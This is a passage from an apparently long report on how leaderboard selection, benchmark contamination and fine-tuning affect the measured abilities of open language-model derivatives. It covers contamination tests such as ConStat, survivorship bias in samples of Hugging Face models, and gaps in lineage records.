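Those studies measured models as they found or trained them, without picking the top scorers. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tested what happens when a developer does pick by score. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on chemistry questions with 21 combinations of settings, then compared the combination that did best at chemistry with the one that did best when nine other skills also counted. The combination chosen by chemistry alone gained 2.2 points more in chemistry but lost 7.1 points more, on average, in the other skills.

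On two other tasks, using software tools and answering bar exam questions, both ways of choosing led to the same settings, so ignoring the other skills did no harm. But in a narrower comparison of two sets of settings on the tool task, the one that scored 1.03 points higher, or one more right answer out of 97, retained 9.27 points less of the other skills.

Most of the losses were on tests where the model has to write a program, a mathematical solution or a response that follows exact instructions. Scores on MMLU, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and TruthfulQA stayed comparatively stable. Those four and ARC, all multiple choice, make up five of the six tests in version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The sixth, GSM8K, requires a written solution, but some developers trained for it. A model could therefore have lost much of its ability to write such answers and kept most of its leaderboard average.

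A developer would also have had trouble noticing the damage during training. Joshi and colleagues tracked how far the weights moved and how well the model predicted the new data, but neither measure distinguished the harmful settings from the harmless ones.

Some users thought they had noticed such losses. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, a discussion started by ajibawa-2023, one person who enjoyed testing models complained about developers chasing fractions of a point. The tester said these developers' models did worse in use, especially at storytelling, which standard tests can't evaluate. Another comment claimed that merging good fine-tunes with different weaknesses makes a better model overall. Neither comment came with prompts, sample stories or a blind comparison, so both are anecdotes. The storytelling complaint fits the pattern of damage to writing, but a tester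 who knows that a model is a merge may expect it to be bad.

### The Llama 3 gap on GPQA

Llama 3 70B's base version scored 19.67 on GPQA and its chat version scored 4.92, which made Hugging Face wonder whether Meta's extensive instruction tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. Before rescaling, the scores were 39.8% and 28.7% correct. That 11-point gap is too large to be luck on a test with several hundred questions, and the chat version did little better than guessing.

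Answer format could explain some of the gap. The Harness, the leaderboard's testing program, usually scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to each option. The model writes nothing, so the wordiness that seemed to hurt chat models on MATH would not matter. But a chat model that has learned to reason in writing before it answers may do badly when it can't.

Harmon and colleagues found that format can change how much a model appears to have forgotten. Qwen2.5-Coder models, which Alibaba had trained further on code, appeared to have forgotten a lot when they received questions in chat format, but much less when they saw solved examples first. Meta's smaller and slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B showed the opposite of the GPQA gap. Its chat version passed 15.1% of science and technology questions, including GPQA's hardest ones, that the base model had failed,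 and the reverse happened on 5.9%. The comparison favoured the chat version because it could write out its reasoning on the many MMLU questions in the group, while the base model could not. The result still counts against the idea that Meta's instruction tuning simply erases scientific knowledge.

The gap between the two Llama 3 70B models on GPQA is good evidence that the chat version did badly at this form of the test, but weak evidence that it lost scientific knowledge. To find out whether it did, someone would have to give both models the same questions with and without written reasoning. The chat version still ranked second on the new leaderboard, with an average of 36.67, so a model can rank near the top despite a very low score on a skill the leaderboard tests.

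### Whether one general ability lifts everything

Selection would do little harm if all of a model's abilities rose and fell together, and there is a good deal of evidence that they do. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found that a single factor, a hidden quantity inferred from the scores, accounted for 75% of the variance. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single factor in Hugging Face's leaderboard data. If the same held among derivatives of one model, the correlation in the breeding formula would be high, and choosing the top scorers would usually improve untested skills too.

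The evidence is mixed. An earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors, which it interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. In the Hugging Face data, models that did better on IFEval than the general factor predicted tended to do worse on MuSR's long puzzles. One suggested explanation is that some developers tune their models to follow instructions strictly and answer briefly, while others tune theirs for open-ended reasoning.

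A bigger problem is that these studies compare models of very different sizes. In an Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) analysed results from the Open LLM Leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models tend to be better at almost everything, but fine-tunes of Mistral 7B are all the same size, so choosing among them can't take advantage of this.

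A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose size accounts for 75% of the variance in the scores on each of two tests. Then

correlation among all models = 0.75 + 0.25 × correlation among models of the same size

If the correlation among models of the same size is 0.3, the correlation among all models is 0.83. If it is −0.3, the overall correlation is still 0.68. Either result would look like strong support for a general ability, but in the breeding example the untested skill falls by 1.1 points in the first case and 4.9 in the second. Size is not the only factor, though. After Kearns separated it from the models' other capabilities, those capabilities still helped to predict scores on tests left out of the analysis.

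The best evidence about derivatives of a single model comes from Joshi and colleagues' chemistry experiment. Across settings, changes in most of the nine other skills correlated strongly with one another. This is probably because overly aggressive training damages many skills at once, although the pattern looks like a general factor. Up to a point, however, higher learning rates improved the model's chemistry while making its other skills worse.

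Leaderboard selection can protect untested skills if developers don't train for the leaderboard's tests. A low score can then be a sign of general damage, so choosing the top scorers removes many damaged models. Once developers train for those tests, scores can rise while other skills get worse. GSM8K and TruthfulQA had both been included in fine-tuning data, so their scores were poor indicators of damage to other skills.

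Even a few tests can give a useful warning if developers do not train for them. Joshi and colleagues chose their settings again using only three of the nine other skills: general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful requests. They had picked these three because they worked for chemistry. On the tool and bar exam tasks, using the three skills led to the same settings as using all nine.

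## Measuring how much of a score carries over to new questions

Benchmark-specific gain disappears when a model gets new questions about the same skill. To measure it, a researcher needs new questions and a way to tell how hard they are. A model that gets 72% of the old questions right and 60% of the new ones may have memorized part of the old test, or the new questions may be harder. Scores from other models help distinguish these explanations.

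### How ConStat corrects for difficulty

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) builds a statistical test on this idea. It uses "contamination" for any part of a score that does not carry over, even if no test question leaked, because choosing models or settings by benchmark score can have the same effect as a leak. The term therefore means much the same as benchmark-specific gain.

Besides the suspect model, the method needs reference models that probably have little benchmark-specific gain. Dekoninck and colleagues used about 20, from developers such as Meta, Google and Microsoft, and added an imaginary model that guesses at random. The method also needs a reference benchmark, which tests the same skill with different questions.

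Every reference model takes both tests. The program sorts the scores on each test and pairs them by rank, from lowest to highest. It then fits a smooth curve, H, through the pairs. H converts a score on the reference benchmark into the score that a model of the same rank should get on the original. Pairing by rank reduces the effect of random variation in individual models' scores. In simulations with noisy scores, pairing each model's own two scores instead produced too many false alarms.

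The estimated excess is

δ = S_D(M) − H(S_ref(M))

where S_D(M) is model M's score on the original benchmark and S_ref(M) is its score on the reference benchmark. In the paper's illustration, a model scores 60% on the reference benchmark. The curve converts this to 37%, which means that the original test is much harder. But the model scores 72% on it, an excess of 35 points. Simply subtracting one score from the other would have given 12.

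The estimate depends on which reference models and questions the researchers happened to use. To allow for this, the program repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing models and questions at random from the original sets, with repeats allowed. This technique, bootstrapping, gives a lower bound on the excess:

lower bound = 2δ − δ₉₅

Here δ₉₅ is the value that 95% of the repeated estimates fall below. If the bound is above zero, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance.

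### Rewordings, new questions and related tests

Dekoninck and colleagues used three kinds of reference benchmark. First, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo reword the original questions. A model that does worse on the rewordings has memorized the exact text, which they consider the worst kind of contamination. Second, they had GPT-4 Turbo write about 1,000 new questions in the style of each benchmark. A model that does well on the rewordings but worse on the new questions has learned particular problems rather than the general method. Third, they used existing tests of similar skills (MathQA for GSM8K, SciQ for ARC and LAMBADA for HellaSwag). They consider a higher score on the original than on the related test the mildest kind of contamination, because even small differences between two tests can affect a model's score.

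To check the method, they trained Llama 2 7B's chat version and Microsoft's small Phi-2 on half of a benchmark. The gap between that half and the held-back half gave the true excess. These are some of the GSM8K results for Llama 2, in points:

| Training data | Score | True excess | Estimate from rewordings | Estimate from new questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions, five passes | 92.1 | 79.4 | 40.4 | 82.8 |
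| Reworded test questions, five passes | 64.6 | 50.4 | −6.8 | 55.7 |
| Test questions mixed with other data, one pass | 69.8 | 50.7 | 32.4 | 57.0 |
| Reworded test questions mixed with other data, one pass | 40.5 | 20.7 | −4.5 | 25.7 |

Developers who train on reworded test questions can evidently avoid detection by a test made of rewordings, but not by one made of new questions. Across all four benchmarks, the test with new questions detected 60 of the 61 usable models. Only one rival method could work without clean test questions for tuning, and it detected 16%. Because all 61 models had been trained on test material, this trial provides little evidence of how often new questions would wrongly flag a model that hadn't been. Dekoninck and colleagues checked the rate of false flags in simulations.

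The estimates from new questions followed the true excess closely, but on GSM8K they were too high for 17 of the 18 models, by 3.6 points on average. The held-back half may have been slightly easier by chance, which would make the true excess look too small. Either way, an estimated excess of a few points on GSM8K calls for caution.

### The top 7B models of May 2024

Dekoninck and colleagues then tested the three highest-ranked 7B models on the Open LLM Leaderboard as of May 4, 2024: Experiment26-7B, Mistroll-7B-v2.2 and multi_verse_model. On GSM8K, ARC and HellaSwag, the three models' scores were within two questions of one another. They are probably close relatives, so their results amount to little more than one case. The table compares Experiment26 with Mistral 7B, the base model behind many of the leaderboard's 7B derivatives. It gives the estimated excess in points:

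| Original test | Reference benchmark | Mistral 7B | Experiment26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Rewordings | −0.9 | 2.1 |
| GSM8K | New questions | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| GSM8K | MathQA | −7.7 | 29.7 |
| ARC | Rewordings | 0.8 | −3.8 |
| ARC | New questions | 2.2 | −0.5 |
| ARC | SciQ | −4.5 | 22.4 |
| HellaSwag | Rewordings | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | New questions | 3.1 | −3.3 |
| HellaSwag | LAMBADA | −0.4 | 13.1 |
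| MMLU | Rewordings | 1.9 | −1.4 |
| MMLU | New questions | 1.9 | 1.4 |

The three models' excess on new GSM8K-style questions is about 9 points in the paper's main text but 7.2 to 7.6 in its detailed results. The lower bound for Experiment26 is 3.2 points. That model shows no clear sign of having memorized exact wording, and its scores on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU carried over to new questions.

The excesses over the related tests are much larger, 12 to 30 points for all three models, but harder to interpret. GSM8K lets a model write out its reasoning, while MathQA requires it to pick an option immediately. A small model trained to reason in writing will therefore seem to have a large excess. InternLM2-Math-7B, a specialized mathematics model, had an excess of 39 points over MathQA and none over new GSM8K-style questions.

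Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that the leaders' inflated scores could come from selection among thousands of models, made worse by people who tune merge settings on benchmarks. By the earlier calculation, luck from one round of selection among 1,000 equally good variants would add about 2 points on GSM8K, which is too little to explain an excess of 7. Repeated selection or leaked questions could add more. But Mistral 7B has an excess of 8.3 points, and nobody had picked it from among many leaderboard derivatives.

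### How much the leaders inherited from Mistral 7B

Dekoninck and colleagues do not trace the three models' parents. If Mistral 7B was their ancestor, as is likely for leading 7B models of that time, they could have inherited their whole GSM8K excess from it. Their excess is one point smaller than Mistral's, which means little when each estimate is uncertain by about 4 points.

However, further training can apparently remove the excess. Mistral AI's first two chat models scored no higher on GSM8K than on new questions in the same style, with estimated differences of −2.5 and −4.3, while their base models had differences of 8.3 and 6.6. The leaderboard models may have kept the excess from Mistral's base models, or lost it and gained a new one from their own training data. Running the same test on every model in the lineage would show which.

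The results also show how much of the derivative's improvement was real. Subtracting the excess from a model's score gives the score that its performance on the reference benchmark predicts. For GSM8K, the new questions predict 39.0 − 8.3 = 30.8 for Mistral 7B (after rounding) and 74.5 − 7.6 = 66.9 for Experiment26. The next table gives the difference between the two models on each test, in points:

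| Test | Actual scores | Predicted from new questions | Predicted from the related test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +35.5 | +36.1 | −1.9 |
| ARC | +13.5 | +16.2 | −13.3 |
| HellaSwag | +5.0 | +11.3 | −8.6 |

Experiment26's lead over Mistral 7B on GSM8K carried over almost completely to new questions of the same kind. Both models' GSM8K scores were too high by about the same amount, so the comparison between them was fair. This is good evidence that the leading derivatives had learned something beyond the test.

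On the related tests, the derivative did no better than the base model and probably worse. The MathQA figure is uncertain by more than 10 points, but the drops on SciQ and LAMBADA are larger than their margins of error. These drops resemble those that Zhou and colleagues found after training models on benchmark data, but ordinary chat training may be responsible, because Mistral AI's chat models show similar drops from their own base models. The first lost 7.5 points by the LAMBADA measure, and the second lost 12.0 by the SciQ measure. Converting results to another test's scale can also make a small drop look large.

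The new questions have a weakness too. GPT-4 Turbo wrote them, so they are probably easier for that model, as Dekoninck and colleagues warn. They may also be easier for models trained on text from similar models. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, which was trained partly on synthetic text, scored 5 to 7 points higher on the new ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU questions than on the originals, after the correction for difficulty. Many leaderboard derivatives were also trained on other models' answers, so the new questions may hide some of those derivatives' benchmark-specific gain.

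Reference models can also hide a benchmark-specific gain, because ConStat measures a model's excess relative to them. If the tested model and the reference models all have the same gain, the estimate is zero. Dekoninck and colleagues tested each reference model against the rest and removed Mistral 7B. They kept Llama 3 70B, despite an excess of 6.6 points on ARC, because a contaminated reference model makes the test less likely to flag other models.

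### Giving every model the same practice

If some models have practised a task and others have not, another solution is to let them all practise. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, did this with 56 base models of between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models into those trained before November 2023 and those trained later, when developers had begun to describe adding instructions and question-and-answer text to their pretraining data. They then fitted this equation:

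accuracy = chance + α × max(0, log(compute) − threshold) + θ × newer

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train the model, and "newer" is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' average lead over older ones with the same training compute.

That lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests. The older models improved a lot and the newer ones only a little, presumably because the newer ones had already seen similar material.

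They also created such a lead on purpose by giving only some of the older models one pass through the practice data. Those models then scored 8.6 points higher on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K than untreated copies. Further practice for both groups reduced the difference to 0.6 points on each test.

Another experiment suggests that the newer models' MMLU lead came more from familiarity with the format than from memorized questions. Newer models had no significant lead on ARC and HellaSwag, which the leaderboard tested without showing models the answer options. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does, the newer models led by roughly as much as on MMLU.

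Equal practice measures something different from ConStat. A model that has learned real arithmetic from practice problems will do well on new questions, but it may still lose its lead once its rivals have trained on the same problems. Where the skill came from doesn't matter to someone choosing a model to use as it is. The score after equal practice is more useful for choosing a parent to train further, because it shows whether the leader has any ability that its rivals would not gain from a short fine-tune.

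The study compared base models and, in a further experiment, instruction and chat models, with similar results. It did not compare derivatives with their parents. Equal practice also does not reliably remove the effect of leaked questions, since Kocyigit and Yildirim found that practice on clean data could bring it back.

### New questions by hand and altered tasks

People can also write the new questions, which avoids GPT-4 Turbo's biases. Hugh Zhang and colleagues did this in 2024 with GSM1k, a set of grade-school math problems modeled on how GSM8K was made. The difference between a model's scores on the two sets should then show its benchmark-specific gain. Dekoninck and colleagues point out that slight differences between the sets could account for some of the gap, and that GSM1k has no statistical test. Their curve H could provide one, with GSM1k as the reference benchmark.

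MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo published in October 2026, tests programming with altered versions of existing tasks. They started from DeepSWE, which Epoch AI describes as 113 long software engineering tasks that its makers wrote from scratch to limit contamination. Lo and Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 of them, for example by requiring lowercase filenames, and updated the solutions and grading programs to match. An agent that has learned the usual solution to a task may fail the altered version.

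*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats the experiment with two models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in 75.8% of its attempts at the original tasks but only 62.5% at the altered ones, a drop of 13.3 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro dropped by 15.8 points, from 83.8% to 68.0%.

The researchers conclude that the models may have overfitted to familiar tasks. That is plausible, but an added requirement can also make a task harder, which would lower both scores by similar amounts. With 89 tasks, the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance. Kimi kept most of its lead, which was 8.0 points on the original tasks and 5.5 on the altered ones. Separating overfitting from difficulty would require scores from models that could not have been trained for DeepSWE.

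Developers of coding benchmarks also replace their tests outright. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives training leakage and faulty tests as reasons for abandoning that benchmark. In October 2026, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version of the company's coding test and published scores for six models on both versions. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% to 45.5% and stayed first. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9% and went from third place to last. SWE-2 may have been better adapted to the old test, but the new reference solutions also change 89% more lines of code on average, so it may just be weaker on large tasks.

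### The leaderboard's change of tests

Hugging Face ran a much bigger version of this experiment when it replaced all six of the Open LLM Leaderboard's tests in June 2024. Developers had spent a year working towards the old tests and had not yet been able to choose models by their average score on the new ones. If the old ranking reflected general skill, it should have stayed mostly the same on the new tests.

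Some models moved by as many as 59 places, according to *Challenging Human-Level Models*, a DeepLearning.AI news article. Hugging Face named five models from the old top ten whose ranks stayed relatively stable. Four were chat models that companies had made from their own base models: Qwen2-72B, Llama 3 70B, Yi-1.5-34B and Command R+. The fifth was Smaug-72B, a fine-tune by Abacus AI, so at least one outside developer's derivative kept a relatively stable rank on the harder tests.

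The new leaderboard's first ranking doesn't show how hobbyists' derivatives did in general. Hugging Face began by evaluating models from its hand-picked list of recommendations, which included well-known companies and respected community developers. Most models produced by long chains of merges had not yet been evaluated, so their absence from the top ten is not evidence that they failed.

Individual tests are more informative than the overall rank. Scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA correlated reasonably well with the old MMLU scores, which suggests that some of what MMLU measured carried over to the new tests. MATH scores generally correlated with GSM8K scores too, but some models that did well on GSM8K scored almost zero on MATH. This would be expected if those models had learned to solve GSM8K's problems but little other mathematics.

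Difficulty alone can produce very low scores, however. Suppose the chance of a right answer follows a simpler version of the formula that Mencattini and colleagues used for MERGE³:

probability of a right answer = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

Without any overfitting, a model with an ability of 1.1 gets 75% on a test of difficulty 0 and 5% on a test of difficulty 4. A better model, with an ability of 2.2, gets 90% and 14%. Both models score much lower on the harder test, but their order stays the same. A fall to near zero is therefore weak evidence of overfitting unless other models with similar GSM8K scores did much better.

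Even then, some of the near-zero scores may have come from the MATH formatting fault that Hugging Face corrected in 2025. GSM8K's own formatting rule had given several models, mostly from the company 01.AI, a score of zero. Anyone judging by that score would have thought they could not do arithmetic, but they then did decently on MATH.

The overall ranks are even harder to interpret, because Hugging Face changed more than the questions. It also tested new skills, such as following exact instructions, rescaled the scores, and updated the testing program so that it could present questions in each model's chat format. Any of these changes could move a model up or down, especially where many models had nearly equal averages.

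A fairer way to use the change would be to apply ConStat's method to pairs of similar tests, such as MMLU and MMLU-Pro, with reference models that nobody had tuned for the old leaderboard. Comparing random samples of high-ranked and low-ranked derivatives could then show whether the excess grew with rank.

### Comparing parent and child on other skills

Testing a model on new arithmetic problems cannot show whether it has become worse at telling stories. Evaluators would need to compare the model with its parent on skills that were not used to select it. The SciQ and LAMBADA results come close to this, but Dekoninck and colleagues chose those tests because they resemble the leaderboard's tests.

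Using the same questions for both models makes small losses easier to detect, because questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out of the comparison:

standard error of the change ≈ √(newly failed + newly passed) / number of questions

Suppose a parent and child answer the same 1,000 questions in French, and the child fails 80 that the parent passed and passes 50 that the parent failed. The child has lost 3 points, with a standard error of 1.1 points, so luck is an unlikely explanation. If each had answered a different set of 1,000 questions and got about 60% right, the standard error would be about 2.2 points, and luck could easily explain a 3-point loss.

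Because stories have no answer key, a researcher could have both models write from the same prompts and ask readers which story they prefer, without telling them which model wrote which. If readers choose the parent's story 55% of the time, the difference from an even split reaches two standard errors at about 400 pairs. Researchers cannot detect a difference that small from a few users' impressions, such as the complaints about merges' storytelling.

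The researcher should choose the skills before seeing any results. With 20 tests and a standard error of 1.1 points on each, the worst result would show a loss of about 2 points even if the child model had lost nothing. Trying more than one question format also helps, since a chat model may fail a question in a format meant for base models that it could answer in another format.

Confirming a loss would not show that leaderboard selection caused it. Testing each model in the lineage could reveal which round of training or merging caused the loss, unless the developers have deleted the ancestors, as Marcoroni's did. The researcher would also need to test the model's siblings, which were made from the same parent in the same way but scored lower on the leaderboard. If the siblings lost as much French as the selected model did, the loss came from the training rather than the selection.

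## Why surviving models mislead about inherited capability

Comparing one derivative with its parent shows what that derivative lost. A broader question is how much of a parent's ability a typical derivative keeps. For a single test, the share is

share kept = (child's score − chance score) / (parent's score − chance score)

If a parent model scores 75% on a test with four options per question and its child scores 65%, the child has kept (65 − 25) / (75 − 25) = 80% of the parent's margin over the 25% expected from guessing.

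The answer for a typical derivative depends heavily on which derivatives a researcher measures. Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen (2026), in *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories*, tested more than 2,000 models from four families on about 2,500 questions. The questions came in equal parts from ARC, WinoGrande, MMLU, GSM8K and the programming test MBPP, so guessing would earn about 20 points. The last two columns apply the formula to their results, with the best official version in place of the parent:

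| Family | Best official version | Random model | Top scorer | Share kept by random model | Share kept by top scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 71.6 | 58.8 | 73.2 | 75% | 103% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 78.3 | 59.9 | 79.1 | 68% | 101% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.6 | 43.1 | 69.6 | 65% | 139% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.3 | 60.1 | 74.7 | 78% | 107% |

The average model in the pool did much worse than the official version, but someone who looked only at the top scorers would conclude that derivatives keep all their inherited capabilities and often improve on them.

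The figures for random models are probably too low, though. The best official version may be a company's own chat model, while many derivatives were built from the base model and never had the chat model's abilities to lose. Kahana and colleagues also cut off answers to multiple-choice questions after 50 tokens, so a model that reasons in writing before choosing could fail questions it can answer.

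### Models missing from the sample

Many derivatives never reach a researcher's sample. A developer who trains five versions may publish only the best. If the versions' scores follow a bell curve, models published this way will score, on average, 1.16 standard deviations above the mean of all the versions trained. Some developers later delete their models, as Marcoroni's developers did, and others never submit them to a leaderboard.

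Researchers then apply their own filters. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of popularity, began with 2.67 million models on the Hub. Removing recent and very small models left 967,002, and requiring at least two likes cut that by 93%, to 66,909. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 of 1.88 million models but 97.6% of all downloads. Both filters make sense for studying what people use, but they would be a poor start for a study of inheritance, because few people like a broken model or keep downloading it.

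Popularity also selects for things other than ability. Wu and colleagues found that popular models had longer documentation, more code examples and more links to papers and GitHub. Given one popular and one unpopular model, a program using such features could identify the popular one about 85% of the time. The study did not measure ability, and developers who expect attention may write more documentation. Downloads and likes correlated at only 0.36, so a sample of the most-downloaded models would differ from one of the most-liked.

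Even Kahana and colleagues, who tried to include obscure models, missed many failures. In each family they chose the 300 most popular fine-tunes and 100 others at random, and did the same for adapters (small sets of added weights that leave the parent's weights unchanged). Many of these failed to download or run, leaving between 280 and 650 models per family. The random models in the table therefore come from a pool of mostly popular models that worked.

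### Popular models and hidden gems

Kahana and colleagues tested whether the most popular models are also the best. They treated the top 1% of each model family by downloads as the popular group, and defined a "hidden gem" as a model outside that group that scores in the top 1% of its family and beats every popular model. They found hidden gems in all four families on every test. The best Llama 3.1 8B derivative scored 96.0 on GSM8K, compared with 83.2 for the best popular version. In the Mistral family, the best derivative scored 80.7 and the popular version 40.6.

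Some of the smaller gains could be luck. The best Qwen2.5 7B derivative led by 1.1 points on ARC, which is five or six questions, and it was the best of hundreds of models. Luck cannot explain leads of 13 or 40 points, but benchmark-specific gain might explain part of them. Four of the five tests came from version 1 of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and the study used no new questions. But Experiment26's lead over Mistral 7B on GSM8K was almost as large, and Dekoninck and colleagues found that it carried over to new questions.

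The gems were hard to find because developers rarely advertised these models' strengths. Of 24 gems, 19 had no performance figures in their documentation, and only two had figures for a relevant skill.

This is good evidence that popularity does not identify the best model in a family. It is weaker evidence about popular derivatives, because the popular models are mostly official releases. In the Qwen2.5 3B family, the official base and chat versions accounted for more than 80% of downloads. The best official version ranked between 30th and 62nd in its family, ahead of 78% to 95% of the models tested. A sample of popular models can therefore miss the best derivatives and still make the typical derivative look better than it is.

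### Sixty merges from three ancestors

A sample can also be much smaller than it looks. Suppose a researcher tests 60 merges and finds that they kept 95% of their parents' ability on average. If 20 of them descend from each of three ancestors, they share most of their weights and probably most of their strengths and weaknesses. The effective sample size is

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

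where n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between members of the same family. With a correlation of 0.9, the 60 merges are worth 60 / (1 + 19 × 0.9), or about 3.3 independent models.

This makes the average much less certain. If the share kept varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, 60 independent models would give a standard error of 1.3 points, but these 60 give 5.5. Testing more merges from the same ancestors would hardly help, because the effective number of models can never exceed 3 / 0.9 = 3.33. Spreading the same 60 tests over 12 families of five would raise it to 13, but only if the families are unrelated. They would be related if all the ancestors were fine-tunes of Mistral 7B.

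The correlation of 0.9 is only an example, but closely related models clearly do behave alike. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (Oyama, Yamagiwa et al., 2025) measured the probability that 1,018 models, nearly all from the leaderboard's first version, assigned to each of 10,000 passages. Models of the same family clustered together, and 42 dimensions captured 90% of the variation. A copy of Llama 3 8B uploaded by another user was almost indistinguishable from the original. The leaderboard's second version also contained apparent duplicates. T-VisStar-v0.1 and T-VisStar-7B-v0.1, submitted two days apart, have identical scores on all six tests.

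Biologists have the same problem when they compare species. Suppose a biologist studies 30 species of whale and 30 of mouse to find out whether large animals live longer. The whales may have inherited both their size and their long lives from one ancestor, so the 60 species amount to little more than a single comparison. One standard solution, the method of independent contrasts, compares close relatives with each other:

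contrast = (trait of species A − trait of species B) / √(t_A + t_B)

Here t_A and t_B are how long each of the two species has evolved separately. Whatever they inherited from their common ancestor cancels out, so each contrast reflects only what changed afterwards. Another approach keeps all the species but gives each pair an expected correlation based on how much history the two species share.

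People who study language models have an advantage over biologists because many of the ancestors are still available. They can subtract a parent's score directly from its child's. But a merged model has several parents, so its family history is a network rather than a tree. The simplest version of the biologists' method also assumes that traits drift at random with no preferred direction, which does not seem to be true of language models.

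### How recorded traits change

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) studied family trees drawn from the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. It compared the models' metadata, the labels for details such as licence, languages and task. Children of the same parent resembled each other more than they resembled the parent. If the labels changed at random, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would have changed independently. Fine-tuning must therefore tend to change the labels in the same direction.

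The licence changed in about 15% of the parent-child pairs, usually from a restrictive or commercial licence to a more permissive one, even where the parent's terms might forbid it. The task changed in 23%. Children listed fewer languages than their parents, with a strong shift towards English, and their documentation was about half as long.

Laufer and colleagues studied what developers recorded about their models and did not test the models' skills. A developer who fine-tunes a multilingual model on English data may list only English, although the model can still write good French. Another may copy the parent model's full list of languages even though fine-tuning has ruined the new model's French. The drift towards English in these records is therefore a reason to test derivatives in other languages, but it does not show how much ability they have lost.

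If skills also change in a common direction, comparing sibling models will not reveal it. Ten fine-tunes that had all lost the same amount of French would look equally good at it, and only comparing their scores with their parent's would show the loss.

### Predicting scores from relatives

In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) collected results for 2,934 models on 21,065 questions from version 2 of the leaderboard and used the models' lineages to predict their performance.

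Their simplest method predicts a model's result on a question by averaging the results of its parents, children and other close relatives. Their main method assigns a list of numbers to every model and every question, and multiplies the two lists to estimate the chance of a right answer. It chooses the numbers to fit the known results, but with a penalty for making relatives too different:

penalty = (λ / 2) × sum of squared differences between the lists of related models

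The larger λ is, the more a model's prediction depends on its relatives. For comparison, Tamura and colleagues also trained a neural network that knew each model's size, architecture and type (fine-tune, merge or other) but not its parents. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual scores:

| Method | 18 models from the Qwen2.5 7B family | 200 models of all kinds |
|---|---|---|
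| Main method, with lineage penalty | 0.719 | 0.579 |
| Average of relatives | 0.367 | 0.523 |
| Neural network without lineage | 0.460 | 0.256 |

Lineage evidently helps to predict scores, but the result across all kinds of models partly reflects size. A fine-tune of a 70-billion-parameter model also has 70 billion parameters, so its relatives' scores would be informative even if it inherited nothing else. The neural network had the models' sizes as input and still did badly, but Kearns found that size was the dominant influence on leaderboard scores, so the network may have used this information poorly. The Qwen2.5 7B result avoids this problem because all the models are the same size, but it rests on only 18 test models, and the usual 95% interval around 0.719 runs from about 0.38 to 0.89.

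The prediction could also reflect inherited benchmark-specific gains, because Tamura and colleagues used the same tests for parents and children. If a parent had memorized the answers to 50 questions, its children would tend to get those 50 right too, and relatives' results would predict this just as they predict real skill. To separate the two, a researcher could check whether relatives' scores on the old questions also predict a model's score on new ones, after a correction for difficulty like ConStat's.

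Parent and child models' scores can be highly correlated even when the children have lost much of their parents' ability. If every child scored exactly 10 points below its parent, the correlation would be perfect.

### Gaps in lineage records

All of this work depends on knowing which model came from which, but the records are poor. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) estimates that more than 60% of the relationships between models on Hugging Face are unknown, mainly because uploaders often don't name the parent models. Naming a parent is optional, and Hugging Face does not verify what developers enter.

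The leaderboard's own records had similar gaps. The copy of its results on Hugging Face lists Matter-0.2-7B-DPO as its own base model, with a generation of 0, although it is a fine-tune from the Mistral family. L-3.1-Science-Writer-8B is no longer on the Hub, and its entry has "Removed" in place of a base model. In *merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*, fblgit complained about untagged merges and said that some were in the top 50.

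Missing parents also make lineages look shorter than they are. The generation column stops at 10, but Hugging Face described some of the leaderboard's top models as the result of more than 20 steps, and Laufer and colleagues found chains of nearly 40 generations on the Hub. Because documentation gets shorter from parent to child, the record is probably least complete for the models with the longest histories.

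How researchers clean these records can add further bias. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only parent-child pairs in which both models are in its data, so children of deleted models drop out. It also assigns each merge a single parent, the one with the most downloads. This is reasonable for counting lineages, because a merge with five parents would otherwise count five times, but in a study of inheritance it could credit a popular parent with a skill that came from an obscure one.

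### Inferring lineage from weights and answers

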